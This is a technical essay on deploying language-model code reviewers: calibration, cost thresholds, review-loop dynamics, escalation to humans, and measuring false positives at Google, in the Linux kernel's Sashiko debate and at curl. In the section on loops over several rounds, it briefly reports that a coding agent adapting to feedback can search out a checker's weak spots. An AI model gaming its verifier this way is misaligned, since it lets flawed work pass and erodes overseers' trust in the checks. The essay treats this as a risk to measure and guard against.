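The rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Suppose a reviewer gives each artifact in a group a 3% chance of a defect, but 10% of them are flawed. The team would approve them all at an average cost of 2R per artifact, whereas rejecting them all would cost 0.9R. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove for a closely related rule that the expected cost grows with the size of such a bias, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

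Recent models' stated confidence isn't accurate enough for a threshold as low as 4.8%. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether texts were faithful to their sources and how sure they were. With a plain rubric, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 8.0 to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the smallest of these averages is larger than the range from 0 to 4.8%, although they don't show how large the gap is within that range.

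The gap narrowed to between 3.3 and 13.5 points when the prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, which is a blunt correction because every model gets it whether or not it is true. Hsiao's study did not include coding, so the figures for code review could be better or worse.

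A model can also be well calibrated on one kind of task and badly on another. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return probabilities instead of text. One of them, Clef, had a calibration error of 0.02 on questions with definite answers and 0.18 on a mixture of user questions. Another, Solar, had an average confidence of 90% on the mixed questions but was right 67% of the time. These models chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from estimating the chance of a defect.

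Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed a decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, in tasks such as approving loans and flagging toxic comments. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

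A team can correct a biased score if the score at least tends to be higher when a defect is present. Lin and colleagues describe the usual method, Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past cases:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b)),

where s is the model's raw score, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The method can't help if the score hardly varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

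AUROC is a useful check before fitting a curve to confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5. *VERDI* (2026) computes confidence from the verification steps a judge writes down, and reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.91 on GPT models and 0.56 to 0.70 on Qwen models. Confidence scores with an AUROC near 0.56 contain too little information for any curve to make them useful.

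The calibration set must also match the mix of flawed and sound work in use. Suppose half of the artifacts in the set were flawed, and an artifact's corrected score is a 20% probability of being flawed, or odds of 1 to 4. If only one artifact in ten is flawed in use, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. With a threshold of 4.8%, this adjustment changes a rejection to an approval.

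Checking a low threshold takes a lot of data. If people inspect 60 artifacts that the reviewer scored below the threshold and find no defects, the true share of flawed artifacts below it could still be nearly 5%.

### Choosing a prompt when the reviewer only says yes or no

A reviewer that returns only a verdict has no probability to compare with the threshold, but the team can still choose the prompt with the lowest expected cost. If a share π of submissions is flawed, the average cost per submission is

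π × (false approval rate) × A + (1 − π) × (false rejection rate) × R.

The rates Jin and Chen measured on HumanEval's short functions, with a verdict-only prompt and a stricter one that also asked for an explanation and a fix, can serve as an example. Suppose one submission in five is flawed. For GPT-4o, the costs are:

- Verdict only: 0.2 × 2.44% × A + 0.8 × 26.2% × R = 0.0049A + 0.210R
- With explanation and fix: 0.2 × 0% × A + 0.8 × 73.2% × R = 0.585R

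The stricter prompt is cheaper when 0.0049A is greater than 0.376R, which means that a false approval has to cost more than 77 times as much as a false rejection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stricter prompt caused 3 fewer false approvals and 16 more false rejections, so the break-even ratio is

(0.8 × 16) / (0.2 × 3) = 21.3.

The table shows the cost of 100 submissions, in multiples of R. The two models made the same number of each type of error under the verdict-only prompt, so they share a column.

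| Cost of a false approval | Approve everything | Verdict only, either model | GPT-4o, explanation and fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R | 20 | 21.5 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| 20R | 400 | 30.7 | 58.5 | 31.2 |
| 100R | 2,000 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 41.0 |

When the two errors cost the same, the team would do slightly better without a reviewer. At 20R, Claude's two prompts lead to almost equal costs, and at 100R the stricter prompt is better for both models.

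For GPT-4o, though, asking only for an explanation is better than either prompt, because it was just as safe and breaks even at 53 instead of 77.

These ratios are rough because they depend on very few false approvals. GPT-4o made four, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.1%, and its break-even ratio anywhere from about 30 to 280. Claude's ratio would be 43 using the higher false rejection rate from Jin and Chen's second run of the stricter prompt.

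If only one submission in ten is flawed, the ratios rise to 173 for GPT-4o and 48 for Claude, because there is more sound work to reject wrongly and less flawed work to catch. Jin and Chen call the choice of prompt "inherently cost-sensitive" and recommend stricter prompts where a false approval is unacceptable, but they don't calculate the break-even point.

### What happens over several rounds

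If a reviewer in a review loop rejects a correct artifact with probability f each time, and the agent resubmits it without breaking it, the artifact needs an average of 1 / (1 − f) reviews to be approved. That is 1.36 reviews at GPT-4o's false rejection rate of 26% with the verdict-only prompt, and 3.7 at a rate of 73%.

A flawed artifact gets more chances too. If it stays unchanged and has a 2.4% chance of approval in each round, the chance that it passes within ten rounds is

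1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ = 22%.

Both calculations assume that the verdicts are independent, which is unlikely when the same reviewer reads the same artifact again. A reviewer that detects the defect in round one will probably detect it in round two, and one that reports a nonexistent fault may report it again. With a correlation of 0.7, which is in the range that some juries of one repeated model showed, the chance that a defective artifact passes within ten rounds falls from 22% to about 5%. But the same correlation makes things worse for correct artifacts, because the reviewer would reject some of them almost every time. The average number of reviews before acceptance is then infinite, and a loop without a limit on rounds could run for a very long time on such an artifact.

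In real loops, the agent also changes the artifact between rounds. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, point out that an agent adapting to a checker's feedback can end up searching for the checker's weak spots. False approvals then accumulate even if the checker is reliable on any single artifact. A one-round test may therefore underestimate the false approval rate in later rounds.

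The chance that a flawed artifact passes in at least one round is at most the sum of its chances in each round, even if the rounds aren't independent. If the team wants this chance to be at most 5%, it can allow two rounds when the rate is 2.4% in each. Ten rounds would require a rate of 0.5% or less in each.

Hegazy and colleagues refine this error budget. They convert the checker's recent scores into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. In the simplest case, a 5% budget spread evenly over ten rounds gives each round 0.5%, and the loop accepts a proposal only if its e-value reaches 1 / 0.005 = 200. A wrong proposal has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that threshold, so the chance that the first accepted proposal is wrong is at most 5%, however the agent adapts.

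The method needs logs of earlier runs in which someone checked every proposal, and it assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones. A new model or prompt would probably require new logs. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and protein design, not on code.

### Starting again after a rejection

Some loops discard a rejected artifact and have the agent write a new one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the result for independent attempts. If a share π of attempts is flawed, the chance that an attempt is correct and approved is

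a = (1 − π) × (1 − false rejection rate),

and the chance that it is flawed and approved is

b = π × (false approval rate).

The loop then needs 1 / (a + b) attempts on average, and b / (a + b) of the accepted artifacts are flawed.

With GPT-4o's error rates and one attempt in five flawed, the verdict-only prompt needs an average of 1.7 attempts per accepted artifact, and 0.8% of the accepted artifacts are flawed. The prompt that also asks for an explanation and a fix needs 4.7 attempts and accepts no flawed artifacts at the measured rates. The longer prompt is worth using only if a false approval costs more than about 360 times as much as one attempt.

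Zhao and colleagues also cover loops that require several approvals of the same artifact. Each extra approval multiplies the odds that an accepted artifact is flawed by the false approval rate divided by the true approval rate, here 0.024 / 0.738, or about 1 in 30. If the checks of one artifact were independent, requiring two approvals would cut the flawed share from 0.8% to about 0.03%. If they aren't, the gain could be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues also assume a constant error rate, but in their own experiment GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point to another in a chain of arithmetic steps.

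### When another repair does more harm than good

Most coding agents revise a rejected artifact instead of starting again, and a revision can fix a defect or introduce one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, compare these two effects. Let v be the probability that the current version is correct, f the chance that a revision fixes a flawed version, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. Another revision helps if (1 − v) × f is greater than v × d, which means

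v < f / (f + d).

For example, an agent that fixes 30% of flawed versions and damages 10% of correct ones should revise only if the current version has less than a 75% chance of being correct. If one submission in five is flawed, 52% of the artifacts that GPT-4o rejects under the verdict-only prompt are correct, and revising the rejected artifacts raises the share of them that are correct by about 9 points. Under the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejects many more artifacts, but 75% of them are correct, so revising them gains almost nothing.

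Wu and colleagues show that the approval rate can keep rising while the share of correct artifacts falls, so a team can't judge a loop by how many artifacts pass. On school mathematics problems, their stopping rule used 0.72 rounds of repair on average and gave accuracy 60.6 points higher than always running five rounds. They designed the test to stress the loop, and in some runs the repair step damaged about 94% of correct answers. A good coding agent probably does far less damage, so the gain would be smaller.

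To use the rule, a team needs estimates of f and d. Wu and colleagues take theirs from at most 300 labeled pairs of versions before and after a repair. If such estimates are unreliable, they propose keeping the current version unless a new one does better in the checks by a sufficient margin. That is easy to adopt in code review, since the earlier version is still in the repository.

### Limiting rounds and asking a person

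A review loop with a limit on rounds needs a rule for what happens at the limit. Approving the last version would accept work the reviewer has repeatedly rejected, and discarding it could throw away correct work. If GPT-4o rejects the same artifact three times and the verdicts are independent, the chance that the artifact is correct is 7% under the verdict-only prompt and 61% under the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix. If the verdicts are correlated, the three rejections are even weaker evidence of an error. After three rejections by a strict reviewer, it makes sense to ask a person.

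A person can also settle doubtful cases earlier. Let H be the cost of having a person check an artifact, and assume for now that the person is always right. The expected costs are p × A for approving, (1 − p) × R for rejecting and H for asking, so asking is cheapest when

H / A < p < 1 − H / R.

Suppose a false approval creates 20 hours of work, a false rejection creates one hour, and a human check takes 15 minutes. The team should approve work when the probability that it is defective is below 1.25%, reject it above 75%, and have a person check anything in between. If a check takes 45 minutes, the range worth checking narrows to between 3.75% and 25%. If it takes more than 57 minutes, checking is never worthwhile, and the team should approve below 4.8% and reject above it.

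DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a lower limit of 1 − H / A for an agent that can only act or hand over to a person. The agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below this limit. The limit differs from R / (A + R) because handing over takes the same amount of the person's time whether or not the agent was right.

People make mistakes as well. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which models when an agent should hand over to a stronger one, adds the helper's error rate to the threshold. If a person gets 3% of cases wrong, the lower limit in the example rises from 1.25% to 4.25%. It would then no longer be worth asking a person about an artifact with a 3% chance of a defect.

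*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets such a threshold for content moderation. It calculates the cost of human review as time spent multiplied by the hourly wage and chooses the cutoff on held-out data. A team that reviews code could measure H this way but would still have to guess A.

Another model can replace the person for some cases. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the software accepts confident verdicts from Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities, and sends unsure ones to a stronger model. Lukassen and colleagues' results partly support this. After a change that shouldn't have mattered, such as swapping the order of the answers, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone, or a citation added to the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts.

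*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the cutoff for Jev has to be fitted to each workload. Jev's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones fairly well on ordinary pairs of answers (AUROC 0.87), less well when style is misleading (0.77), and hardly better than chance when it rates prose without a reference (0.52).

Letting the reviewer decide when to hand over a case is risky. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini tended to hand over only when its accuracy was below about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so below 91%. They then told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as handing over, which makes 75% the right threshold. It chose correctly 76% of the time, up from 65%, and 87% of the time when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it had both the ratio and extended thinking, which raised its share of correct choices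 from 62% to 79%.

After training to calculate the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B was right 100% of the time when its prompt contained the accuracy figure to use, and about 84% of the time when it didn't. The arithmetic is therefore the easy part, and ordinary software can do it once the team has a calibrated probability.

### Which findings should block a change

The same rule can apply to single findings, with A as the harm the fault would do. If A is 100R for a critical fault, a 1% chance that the fault is real is enough to stop the change. For a major fault with an A of 10R, the chance must be above 9%, and for a minor one with an A of 0.1R, it must be above 91%.

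Many teams, including Cloudflare, block changes only on severe findings, and some only on confirmed ones. Requiring confirmation protects developers from false alarms, but it would let through the suspected data loss in the severity example, which had a 20% chance of being real. A better rule blocks a change on a confirmed severe finding, holds it on an unconfirmed severe finding until a test or a person confirms or rejects the finding, and sends minor findings to the author as comments.

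Comparing each finding with the threshold separately can also miss their combined risk. Three independent major findings, each with a 5% chance of being real, all fall below the 9% threshold, but there is a 14% chance that at least one is real. The team should combine these probabilities before approving.

### Thresholds that depend on the change

A false approval doesn't cost the same everywhere in a codebase. The figures below are invented for the shop.

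| Change | Cost of a false approval | Reject above |
|---|---|---|
| The color of a button in an internal tool | 2R | 33% |
| The `total_sales` function | 20R | 4.8% |
| A script that deletes old sales records | 500R | 0.2% |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk, since a one-line change at Anthropic would have broken authentication. Classifying changes by what the code can affect is safer, with fixed rules for payments, deletion, logins and personal data. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't choose its risk class.

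According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Anthropic's coding agent combines automated checks and AI reviews with risk-based human approval. This makes sense because a model's verdict alone can't support the lowest thresholds. To show that fewer than 0.2% of the approved deletion scripts are flawed, the shop would have to check about 1,500 of them without finding a defect. Having a person read each script takes much less work.

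## Monitoring whether people act on the findings

A correct, serious and properly rated finding does no good if the developer who reads it doesn't act on it. A team therefore also has to track what happens to its reviewer's findings in daily use. Google had this problem years earlier with static analysis tools, and the measure it chose also works for language models.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an effective false positive as an issue on which developers take no positive action after seeing it. This label doesn't always match whether the report is correct.

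A wrong report doesn't count as a false positive if it leads to a useful edit. In a later account of its tools, Google gives the example of a Java check on hash tables, which store values under keys. The method `contains` looks for a value, and the check warns that the programmer may have meant to look for a key. Even a programmer who did mean the value may switch to the clearer name `containsValue`.

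A correct report still fails if its readers don't understand it. Google had a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, someone who had used other placeholders complained that the check was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of arguments. The check was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`.

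The warning in comment 6 on `total_sales` that totals may come out a little low describes the real bug, but it would probably be an effective false positive. The suggestion to write `total += amount` wouldn't count as one if the developer took it. The measure shows whether people find a report worth acting on, so a team needs both it and precision.

### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs scans compiled Java code for patterns that tend to be bugs. In 2006, Google began running it every night over its whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it wasn't part of their normal work.

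A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a "Fixit" week devoted to the warnings.

| | Warnings | Share of reviewed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing warnings | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed by engineers | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

Of the reviewed warnings, 84% were effective false positives if only a fix counts as positive action, and at most 56% were if a bug report also counts. Google concluded that many of the warnings described actual bugs, but a large fraction weren't important enough to fix.

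In Google's third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments during code review. Google dropped these comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of its effective false positives, and their personal settings gave them different results for the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 developers ran the command-line version, and 20 of them ran it just once.

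Timing also seems to have mattered. Google surveyed developers who had met a problem as a compiler error and others who had received a fix for the same kind of problem in checked-in code. The first group called 74% of the issues real problems, compared with 21% for the second group. Google attributes the difference to testing and review, which have usually caught the worst bugs by the time code is checked in.

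### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

Tricorder, the platform that Google built next, posts results from many analyzers during code review, by default only on the lines a change touches. Each result has a "Not useful" link. A reviewer can also click "Please fix", and the author can click "Apply fix" if the analyzer suggests one. Sadowski and colleagues calculate each analyzer's not-useful rate from these clicks:

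N / (N + P + A),

where N is the number of clicks on "Not useful", P the number on "Please fix" and A the number on "Apply fix".

An analyzer goes on probation when its rate reaches 10%, and its writer then has to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the analyzer off immediately, though they usually work with the writer to fix the problem. Someone also checks a sample of results by hand before launch. Google allows no effective false positives for checks that break the build, because a false alarm would stop a developer with correct code from working.

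The weekly rates can reveal a fault quickly. An analyzer for Java documentation comments had come off probation when a bug introduced in week 24 of 2014 caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. Its developer found the cause using the click logs and bug reports, but the fix didn't come out until week 33.

Tricorder's overall not-useful rate was typically about 5% in 2014, but that doesn't mean developers acted on 95% of the findings. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, and people clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48, less than 1% in total. Most of the other findings were on unchanged lines and didn't appear in the review. Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone looked at.

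Clicks also miss many fixes and dismissals. Many developers fix an issue in their own editor before a reviewer can click "Please fix", and many ignore a bad finding without clicking "Not useful". Sadowski and colleagues still consider clicks a good signal of annoyance, which seems right for spotting a sudden change. But clicks are a poor estimate of the effective false positive rate as Google defines it, because that definition counts findings ignored without a click as false positives, and the click formula leaves them out.

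The 10% limit is a policy and was not derived from the point at which developers give up on a tool. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the first author initially chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches similar systems elsewhere.

### Whether false positives make people stop

Sadowski and colleagues name Coverity, a commercial analyzer, as one tool with the same 10% threshold. A commenter named pm215 gives a looser figure in an online discussion, *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), summarizing the 2010 article by Coverity's developers. According to that summary, the developers aimed for less than 20% false positives and considered more than 30% definitely bad. They also found that the first few reports mattered a great deal, because users who saw bad ones rejected the tool.

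This is a vendor's experience with customers, and it fits what happened to FindBugs. A survey at Microsoft gives weaker support for the claim that false positives make people stop using a tool. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen developers and got 375 answers. The developers ranked false positives third among the annoyances of analyzers, after unwanted checks on by default and badly worded warnings.

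Only 9% of them, or about 34 people, had used an analyzer and then stopped. Their main reasons were these:

| Reason for stopping | Share of those who stopped | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The team no longer required it | 24% | 8 |
| No analyzer met their needs, often because of the programming language | 21% | 7 |
| They moved to a team or company that didn't use one | 18% | 6 |

About 13 people gave other reasons, which may include false positives, but none was as common as these three. Christakis and Bird nevertheless summarize this part of the survey by saying that high false positive rates lead to disuse, which the respondents' answers about stopping don't show.

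The claim could still be true in ways the survey couldn't detect. A team may stop requiring a tool because it raises too many false alarms, and a developer who then stopped using it would truthfully blame the policy. People can also keep a tool running but stop reading its output. One developer wrote that many colleagues ignored their team's analyzer because of its false positives, and those colleagues might not say they had stopped using it.

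Christakis and Bird also asked for the highest false positive rate that developers would tolerate.

| False positive rate | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

They advise tool makers to keep the false alarm rate at or below 15–20%, although more than half of their own respondents would reject a rate of 15%. The answers may overstate how strict people are in practice. When asked to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed bugs, the developers split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms. People may also tolerate more or less than they say in a survey, and the question was about tools they expected to be mechanical and consistent.

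### What silence about a finding means

Reports on model reviewers often give the share of findings that people liked or disliked. Meta's 60% positive votes and Atlassian's thumbs-up counts leave out everyone who didn't vote. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its service's findings as incorrect, but this figure treats everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied.

Suppose a reviewer posts 100 findings. The authors change the code in response to 45 of them, mark one as incorrect, and don't react to the other 54. Three ways of counting give very different results.

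| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share marked incorrect | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Google's not-useful rate, with each change counted as a click | 1 / 46 | 2% |
| Effective false positive rate | 55 / 100 | 55% |

An engineer may say nothing about a finding because it was right and a later commit fixed the problem, because it was too minor or unclear, because it was wrong and explaining why would take longer than moving on, or because they never read it. A rate below 1% is therefore compatible with both an excellent reviewer and one that people mostly skip. The rate would be more informative if reported with the share of findings that led to a change.

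### The Linux kernel's argument over Sashiko

The Linux kernel community argued publicly about how to count such silence. In March, Gushchin (2026) announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google paid for the computing. According to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Gushchin's measurements showed that it found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent issues, all of which human reviewers had missed. False positives were harder to measure. *Sashiko* quotes an estimate of "well within 20 percent range", based on limited manual checks, and says most of the false positives were in a gray zone.

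Andrew Morton, who manages patches to the kernel's memory code, proposed to accept a series of patches only after its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko. Stoakes (2026), in *mm/huge_memory*, objected that only about half of the comments had any value, and that explaining each error would burden people who were already overworked. One comment was a hallucination about a macro that, by its definition, cannot be used as a condition.

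Morton then searched the mailing list for authors' replies to Sashiko reviews that he had forwarded. In 22 cases the author agreed that the patch needed changes, in 2 cases the author saw no need for any, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 reviews had no reply yet. A few more authors wrote that other code needed changing. Morton called this a really high hit rate.

| How to treat the missing replies | Calculation | Hit rate |
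|---|---|---|
| Ignore them and the unclear reply | 22 / 24 | 92% |
| Count 10 as failures | 22 / 35 | 63% |
| Count 15 as failures | 22 / 40 | 55% |

Stoakes used the second calculation and pointed out that even 63% overstates the share of correct comments, because it is the share of reviews with at least one correct comment. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews on the same mailing list, or about 2.3 per review. If each finding has an independent chance q of being valid, a review has a 1 − (1 − q)^2.3 chance of containing at least one valid finding, which equals 63% when q is about 35%. The true figure is probably higher than 35%, because valid findings are likely to cluster in the same reviews. Stoakes's own estimate of about 50% is therefore consistent with Morton's count.

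Both of them may have counted too early. Morton counted within a week of the announcement, and some of the authors who hadn't replied may have been busy. It is fair to count every missing reply as a failure only after authors have had reasonable time to respond.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* also examined whether Sashiko annoyed authors by reporting bugs that predated their patches. About 9% of findings explicitly reported such bugs. 81% of reviews contained none of these findings, but in the rest they took up 28% of the text on average. A program sorted the findings by matching phrases, so the shares are approximate, and the analysis didn't check whether any finding was correct.

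A finding about an older bug can look ignored even though a developer acted on it. In May 2026, a developer sent six fixes for older kernel bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing a new feature, according to a message quoted by Stoakes (2026) in *userfaultfd/pagemap*. The developer had moved the fixes out of the feature's patches at a reviewer's request. If a log counted findings as acted on only when the feature's final version contained an edit in response, it would have recorded all six as effective false positives.

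By May, opinions had split further. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) put Sashiko's false positives at roughly 80–90%. He had asked to stop receiving its emails and no longer read its reviews. In the same thread, Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, estimated that 80–90% of its findings were right and said he trusted them more than human reviews. Neither gave a count to support his estimate. They maintain different parts of the kernel, and Sashiko may have been much better in one than in the other, which is a good reason to measure each part of a codebase separately.

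Kozlowski clearly abandoned a reviewer because of false positives, and the Microsoft survey found hardly any cases like this. Others kept using the reviewer. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, reports that most of the developers they had asked found the false positive rate acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one recent series. Both accounts are anecdotal.

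A high rate of action doesn't prove that the findings are good either. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, warns that a convincing false finding may lead a developer to add a bug. Another commenter replied that this was overblown and that Sashiko was rarely wrong when it insisted on a fix. The danger is probably greater in a review loop, where every edit a coding agent makes in response to a wrong finding would count as positive action.

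### Why curl ended its bug bounty

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, received false vulnerability reports from outsiders and could not simply switch them off. It ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, a decision that project lead Daniel Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Since April 2019, curl had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%.

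Stenberg blames the fall to 5% on AI-generated junk, worse reports by people, and reporters who tried to make any flaw look critical but wouldn't help fix it. So language models weren't the only cause. Stenberg also suspects that the money attracted bad reports. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, didn't see a similar rise in reports, and Stenberg leaves open why curl was affected more.

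The confirmed rate differs from precision in code review because reports of real bugs that aren't security flaws also lower it. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*.

Three months later, the junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that the confirmed rate was back at 15–16% and that many more of the other reports described real bugs. Nearly all reports now involved AI. Curl had removed the reward and returned in March to HackerOne, the platform it had left, and either change could have helped. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models are part of the explanation.

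Although the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had tripled, the maintainers had more unconfirmed reports to read, because reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. In 2025, at least 95 of every 100 reports were not confirmed. With 200 reports and a confirmed rate of 15%, 170 would not be confirmed.

Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 (Feedbagel, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*). In October, about 10 new reports a day came in for a while, and the project decided to handle those of low or medium severity in public, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project couldn't ignore the reports because they are "typically accurate and correct" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*), and ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed.

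In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from an Anthropic scanning service that it had asked to join. The service rated 44 of them low and one medium, and also reported 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. At two hours each, the 45 claims would take one person more than two working weeks. A team should therefore track how many findings people have to check and how long that takes, as well as the share that are right.

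### What to log

A team can't reconstruct reactions later if it didn't record them. One of curl's many complaints about GitHub's private reporting was that it had no labels, so the project couldn't mark AI junk for its statistics, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. For each finding, a log should have at least these entries:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt version and date | Tracing a sudden change to its cause |
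| Type of finding, severity and part of the codebase | Switching off one kind of finding and keeping the rest |
| Whether the reviewer's software posted it or held it back | Checking the filter |
| Whether a person or an agent wrote the change | Keeping automatic edits out of the action rate |
| Reaction: edit, later fix elsewhere, rejection with a reason, or none | Computing the effective false positive rate |
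| Minutes spent checking it, at least for a sample | Estimating the cost |

Software can fill in most of this record, but the reaction to a finding is hard to identify because an edit near the cited line may be unrelated. A program can guess the reaction, and a person can correct a sample of the guesses. The team should also wait a fixed time, perhaps two weeks after the merge, before recording the reaction as "none".

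### Labeling a sample by hand

The log only records how people reacted to the findings, so someone still has to check whether the findings were right. A random sample is fine, but sampling each kind of reaction separately is more informative. The sampled findings can be labeled as described in the section on deciding whether an issue is real.

| Reaction | Findings | Labeled by hand | Real | Estimated real findings |
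|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or later fix | 30 | 10 | 9 | 27 |
| Rejection | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 62 | 30 | 12 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 22 | 53 |

The last column scales each sample up to its group, for example 62 × 12/30 ≈ 25. Precision is therefore about 53%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, while the effective false positive rate is 70%. Most of the difference comes from the 25 real findings that nobody acted on. Making the reviewer more accurate wouldn't get people to act on them. The reviewer should stop reporting any that are nitpicks, and it probably needs to explain the serious ones better. Sadowski and colleagues found that misread wording caused 75% of the complaints about one analyzer.

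The 3 or so wrong findings that led to an edit deserve a look too, because those edits may have broken something.

### When to switch a check off

Google's limits of 10% for probation and 25% for removal are a poor default for a model reviewer. If Stoakes's estimate is right, Sashiko would exceed both, yet several maintainers want to keep it. A team can set its own limit by weighing the effort of checking a finding against the benefit of a real one. If a check takes 10 minutes and a real finding of that type saves an hour on average, showing the findings saves time overall as long as more than one in six is real and leads to a fix.

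That is a minimum, because it ignores how wrong findings affect the reader. A developer who has checked five wrong findings in a row may not read the sixth, and Coverity's experience with first reports suggests that this effect is strongest at the start. It seems sensible to begin with only the most reliable types of finding and add others once people trust the reviewer.

Small counts can mislead. Suppose a type of finding has a true rejection rate of 10%. In a batch of ten findings, the chance of two or more rejections, which looks like 20% or worse, is

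1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%.

With 20 such types, about five would appear to reach double the limit by luck. With 50 findings per type, the chance of seeing 20% or more is about 2.5%. A team might therefore put a type on probation after ten findings but wait for about 50 before removing it.

Rare and severe findings need a different rule, because a type that catches a few real data losses a year could appear useless for months. The team can check these findings with a test or send them to one responsible person, and keep them out of everyone else's reviews. If the team switches off any type, the reviewer should keep producing those findings without posting them. The team can then relabel a sample after each new model or prompt and restore the type if it has improved.

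Switching off a type of finding for a whole project is better than letting each developer hide it. When Google removed personal filters from its review tool, developers complained at once, and their complaints led to the discovery of real faults, including a C++ checker that had been running on Objective-C files while developers hid its results. Sashiko's makers can learn more from Kozlowski's decision to stop reading its reviews if they know which findings caused it, so a reviewer that lets people mute it should prompt them for a reason.

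Finally, a team can test whether the comments lead authors to fix more problems. For one change in ten, chosen at random, it logs the minor findings but doesn't post them. If authors fix 40% of the problems when they see the comments and 15% when they don't, the comments account for about 25 points, and authors would have fixed the other 15% anyway. The team should still post every severe finding, because the test isn't worth risking a data loss.
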